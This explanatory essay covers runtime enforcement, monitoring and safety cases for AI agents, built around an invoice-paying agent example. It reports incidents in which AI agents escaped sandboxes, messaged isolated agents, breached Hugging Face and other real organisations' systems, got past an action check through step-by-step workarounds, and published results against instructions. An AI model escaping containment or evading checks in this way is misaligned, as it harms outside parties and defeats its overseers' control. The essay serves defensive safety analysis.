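Declared links are the weakest kind, because a model can cite a document it didn't use or act on one it never mentions. A document can also influence an action without justifying it. The forged PDF may have caused the payment, but it gives no good reason to make it.

The survey identifies three gaps. The systems rarely combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as debugging, enforcement and audit. None of the 25 entries in its benchmark catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence to outcome. The descriptions of the monitoring and provenance systems don't mention signatures or other protection against later changes. Wang and colleagues assembled the collection by following citations from 15 starting works, and no second person independently checked their classifications. Other systems may well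 have the missing protection.

Several projects test whether a program can find the fault in a trace. TRAIL uses traces in which people marked the errors. AgenTracer inserts faults and replays runs, so the researchers know which agent and step caused the failure. Wang and colleagues regard the measures for locating failures as only partly established and find no agreed measure of how complete or accurate a provenance record is. Experts can draw different but reasonable graphs of the same run, so a program's score against one expert's graph partly depends on how often experts agree.

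A single accuracy figure can also hide the errors that matter. If a program gets all 90 recorded links in a trace right but only five of the ten inferred ones, its overall accuracy is 95%. Explaining why the agent chose ACCT-B depends on an inferred link, so the relevant figure would be 50%.

### Acting on telemetry in time

Telemetry prevents harm only if a person or program acts on it before the harm is done. With three payments in progress at a time and two seconds for each, the agent pays all 300 invoices in 200 seconds. If an employee reads an alert after five minutes, the trace will help recover the money, but every payment will already have been made. A program that pauses the run 20 seconds after the first payment would prevent about 270 of the payments. It needs the authority to pause the run or to make the credential broker stop attaching the bank token.

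Operators also need an alert for missing telemetry, because an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting (OpenTelemetry, 2026). The runtime can send a regular signal to a separate payment gateway, which stops accepting payments when the signal fails to arrive. The gateway should wait only a few seconds for a late signal, because the agent could pay every invoice within the five minutes that the OpenTelemetry Collector retries by default.

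## What the properties leave open in deployment

Even if the company's approvals, credential broker, retries and budget ledger all work correctly, it doesn't know whether it can let the agent handle invoices unsupervised. Each property limits what passes through one component under certain assumptions, and the company can lose money in other ways.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's October post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, also points out that research settings differ from those in which customers use its products. The incidents therefore don't show how often a customer's agent would do the same. They are useful here because both companies explained which of their assumptions had failed.

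### Effects that take another path

Complete mediation is a claim about every route to an effect, so examining the gateway alone cannot establish it. Suppose the gateway correctly refuses to pay invoice 4417 to ACCT-B. The agent then emails a colleague that the payment is stuck, and the colleague makes it through the bank's website, sending the money to the forger.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a much larger case. Many of the agents in OpenAI's training and evaluation runs worked in sandboxes without internet access, but they could use a shared internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident, and it assumed that the agents would get only packages from the service. But the service could reach the internet, and the agents used it to get online and to exchange messages with agents they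 were supposed to be isolated from. In July they compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI also mishandled early warnings. One of its teams had noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a security incident on the same service in early July didn't know the extent of this activity. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the evaluations. It discovered the intrusion after an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

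OpenAI has since added network controls meant to prevent any single compromised service from opening a path to the internet. It also requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluation runs that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident.

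For the accounts agent, the company therefore needs a list of permitted tools and also has to know what each permitted service can reach in turn.

### Permitted actions that do harm together

The accounts agent may reasonably have permission to correct supplier records, because bank details change, and to pay any supplier's default account. But after reading a forged invoice, the agent can change a supplier's default account from ACCT-A to ACCT-B and then pay €200 to it, and each call passes its own check.

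Accountants prevent this through separation of duties, under which nobody who edits a supplier's bank details may also pay that supplier. A runtime can enforce the same rule, because "no payment to an account that this agent entered" is a safety property that the gate can check against the agent's history. That history has to include earlier runs and child agents, since one agent could edit the record and another could pay. Somebody also has to think of the rule first. With 20 permitted kinds of action, there are 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered triples of different actions, and few companies will review them all.

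OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. A check blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then got past the check through steps that could each look acceptable, and told the user that it was doing this to get around the check. OpenAI had assumed that checking actions one at a time was enough.

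OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring it, the company added a monitor that reviews each whole session and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier cases, and reports that they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. The post gives no figures, and a replay doesn't always reproduce what the model did the first time. The severity ratings are also debatable. One missed action would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no harm only because it timed out.

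A monitor like this can catch combinations that nobody listed in advance, but it will sometimes miss one. A payment system needs both the monitor and fixed rules for combinations known to be dangerous.

### Policies and settings that are wrong

A gate enforces the policy an administrator loaded, which may not be the one they intended. If they enter a €500 daily cap in cents, as 50000, but the gate reads the number as euros, it will enforce a cap of €50,000 and log no errors.

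Anthropic's incidents began with a mistake of this kind. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company and its partner Irregular both believed that certain test environments had no internet access. Anthropic told the models the same in its prompts. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic found all of them in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 runs. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

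Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its evaluation partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to keep the keys for the model's interface outside the environment, and follows the same rules itself. In its own evaluations, a new classifier blocks attempts to probe or leave the environment before the tool call runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. Prompts should also set boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing the environment ("You do not have internet access"), since a description can be false.

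Checking before each use would also catch the wrong cap. Before each release, the company can send the gateway a payment that the policy should refuse, such as €501 to another of its own accounts, and stop the release if the payment goes through. Rereading the configuration file is a weaker check, because the reader may repeat the administrator's mistake about units.

### Test results that don't carry over

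OpenAI accepts that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use, and a change of model can matter a lot. When its earlier models reached the limits of a sandbox, they gave up on that part of the task. Its new long-running model kept trying for about an hour, got out, and published its results on a public site, although it had been told to post them only internally. The earlier models' failure to get out was therefore weak evidence of the sandbox's strength.

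Results also depend on the software around the model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure. The rate at which the model did so could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt.

The choice of tasks also affects what behaviour a test reveals. In the evaluation behind the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. A test with only solvable tasks would probably have missed most of this behaviour. Similarly, a company that tests its agent only on invoices it can pay learns little about what the agent does when a supplier's account is closed.

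Load and users can change while the software stays the same. An approver who read five approval cards a day during the trial may get 60 a day at the end of the month. The staff who tested the agent may have written "pay invoice 4417 to the account on file", while a new colleague writes "sort out the overdue ones".

### What a machine-checked proof covers

A proof checked by a program such as Lean or Tamarin has this form:

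if the assumptions A hold, no behaviour of the design M violates the property P.

M is a mathematical description of how the system should work. To apply the result to C, the program the company actually runs, somebody also has to establish that

behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(M), and that A holds in the deployment.

These two conditions are enough for a safety property. If no behaviour of M includes a second payment under one approval, and C can do nothing that M cannot, then C never makes that second payment. The proofs for ASU and commit-time authorization concern models of the designs, so they don't establish either condition for a product.

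The proof can remain correct while the payment goes wrong in any of these ways:

| Link to the product | How it can fail for invoice 4417 | What helps to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The property | P forbids a second payment but allows a first one to a forger | comparing P with the losses the company fears |
| The code | M uses up an approval in one atomic step, but the program does it in two | a proof about the code, or tests that compare it with M |
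| The running version | engineers checked one version and the company runs a later one | a digest of the installed code and settings |
| The assumptions | A requires every payment to pass through the gateway, but a script has its own bank credentials | network tests and the bank statement |

A proof is still valuable because it covers every order of events that M allows, including rare ones that testers are unlikely to try. For example, two workers might use the same approval within a millisecond of each other only once a year. If the proof rules this out for the design, engineers can concentrate on whether the code performs the step atomically.

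### What a test without failures covers

A test in which nothing goes wrong gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Suppose the company runs 300 test payments and none goes to a wrong account. The 95% upper bound on the rate of wrong payments is then about 1%, because any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no wrong payments. The company pays 300 invoices a month, so the test is compatible with up to three wrong payments a month on average. To support a bound of one in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 test payments with none going to a wrong account.

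The calculation assumes independent trials. If the 300 tests are 30 invoices run ten times each, and the agent nearly always treats the same invoice the same way, the company has closer to 30 independent trials and the bound is about 10%.

It also assumes that real payments resemble the test payments. Suppose that 2% of real invoices come with new bank details but none of the test invoices did. The clean result then provides no direct evidence about these invoices, which account for six payments a month and are the most likely to be forged. A forger who finds one invoice layout that fools the agent will also keep using it, so the failure rate in tests on ordinary invoices no longer applies.

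Anthropic's review shows that serious harm can occur even when incidents are very rare. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of missing all six. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. Four of the six runs came from a single test scenario in which the fictional target had the same name as a real website, so the average rate over all runs would have been a poor guide to the risk in that scenario.

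### How much to rely on enforcement

The best argument for runtime enforcement is that it doesn't depend on the model's intentions. A sound gate enforces its policy on every sequence of actions the model proposes, whether the model is honest, mistaken, following planted instructions, or behaving well only because it has detected a test.

Three models behaved differently in Anthropic's incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but again concluded that everything was simulated. A newer internal model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, but an organisation's security should not depend on which of these models is running. Closing the network as intended would have blocked the path that all three used.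 Evidence about a model's behaviour also goes out of date when the vendor replaces the model, while a spending cap works the same way with the new one.

However, even a gate that doesn't depend on the model's intentions is useful only if the model cannot find a way around it, and more capable models are better at finding one. OpenAI's validated sandbox contained flaws that nobody knew about until its agents exploited them.

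Confidence in a boundary can also lead people to remove other protections. Both companies tested their models with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic writes that this is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. When the containment failed, the safeguards that might have limited the damage were missing. An accounts department that relies on the gateway to check approvals could make the same mistake by giving the agent access to a larger bank account and no longer reading the bank statements. The gateway would work as well as before, but a failure would cost more and take longer to discover.

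Additional layers help only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Three checks that each miss one harmful action in ten would together miss one in 1,000 if their misses were independent. But if a team exempts a class of runs from all three, the checks will miss every harmful action in those runs. OpenAI's reasoning monitors, for instance, covered many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the incident happened.

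The argument from intentions is a good reason to build the gateway and set a low cap, but it gives little reason to raise the cap or drop other checks, because the gateway provides no evidence that the agent behaves well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

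Evidence about gateways and evidence about models can support a decision to deploy only if somebody explains how they fit together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases, which safety-critical industries have long used for this purpose. A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Because the argument is specific to that context, a case for an agent that pays known suppliers up to €500 a day wouldn't cover the same agent once it can add new suppliers.

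On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

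The proposal combines evidence about the model's behaviour with evidence about the systems around it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, it has three technical parts:

- **Alignment training:** developers remove tasks that reward cheating and track whether the model recognises that it is being tested.
- **Containment:** they repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, along with every service that the model can reach during training.
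- **Monitoring:** a live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts a person and can pause the run automatically. Developers also keep records of the agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter afterwards.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the proposal, describes a review process in which a member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims.

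These are sensible checks, but everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to train the model. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish its conclusions, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of an earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

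OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the balance of evidence should change between training and deployment. During training, OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring because it is less certain of the model's alignment. As the model gains access to more of the outside world, alignment and system-level controls become more important.

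A company that builds an accounts agent on somebody else's model needs its own safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an earlier proposal, asks frontier developers to explain why their systems are safe enough but doesn't extend this to companies that build products on those systems. The accounts department's case might claim that the agent is unlikely to lose more than €1,000 a month to forged invoices, and support this with four narrower claims:

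| Claim | Evidence about the runtime | Evidence about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Payments leave only through the gateway | network tests, and a bank statement that matches the gateway's records | attempts by the current model to find another route, in a closed test environment |
| The gateway makes only approved payments | a proof of the design and tests of the installed version | none, if the gateway is sound |
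| Few forged invoices get approved | approval cards generated from the stored call | failure rates for the agent and the approvers on forged invoices |
| Somebody stops a bad run in time | a drill in which an alert pauses payments | tests of whether the monitor recognises a run that is going wrong |

Neither kind of evidence is enough for the main claim. Suppose tests indicate that the agent proposes paying a forger on at most 1% of invoices, and approvers miss half of these proposals. With 300 invoices a month, up to 1.5 forged payments would go through each month on average, but these figures don't limit the size of each payment. A gateway rule that caps total payments to new accounts at €1,000 a month limits the loss, whatever the agent proposes. But the cap alone would let a forger take €1,000 every month.

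The calculation also depends on correctly measuring how often approvers miss forgeries. A forgery that fools the agent is probably more convincing than an average one, so approvers may miss more than half of the forgeries that reach them. The company should test approvers on forgeries that have already fooled the agent.

A safety case also has to specify what would invalidate it. OpenAI's proposal calls for a plan to pause all affected training runs when a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument. If the company changes the accounts agent's model, the old failure rates become unreliable, and the company has to search again for routes around the gateway because the new model may find one the old model missed. The proof of the gateway's design remains valid. If the company instead gives the agent another tool that can send money, the cap won't limit the total loss until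 payments through that tool count towards the cap too.
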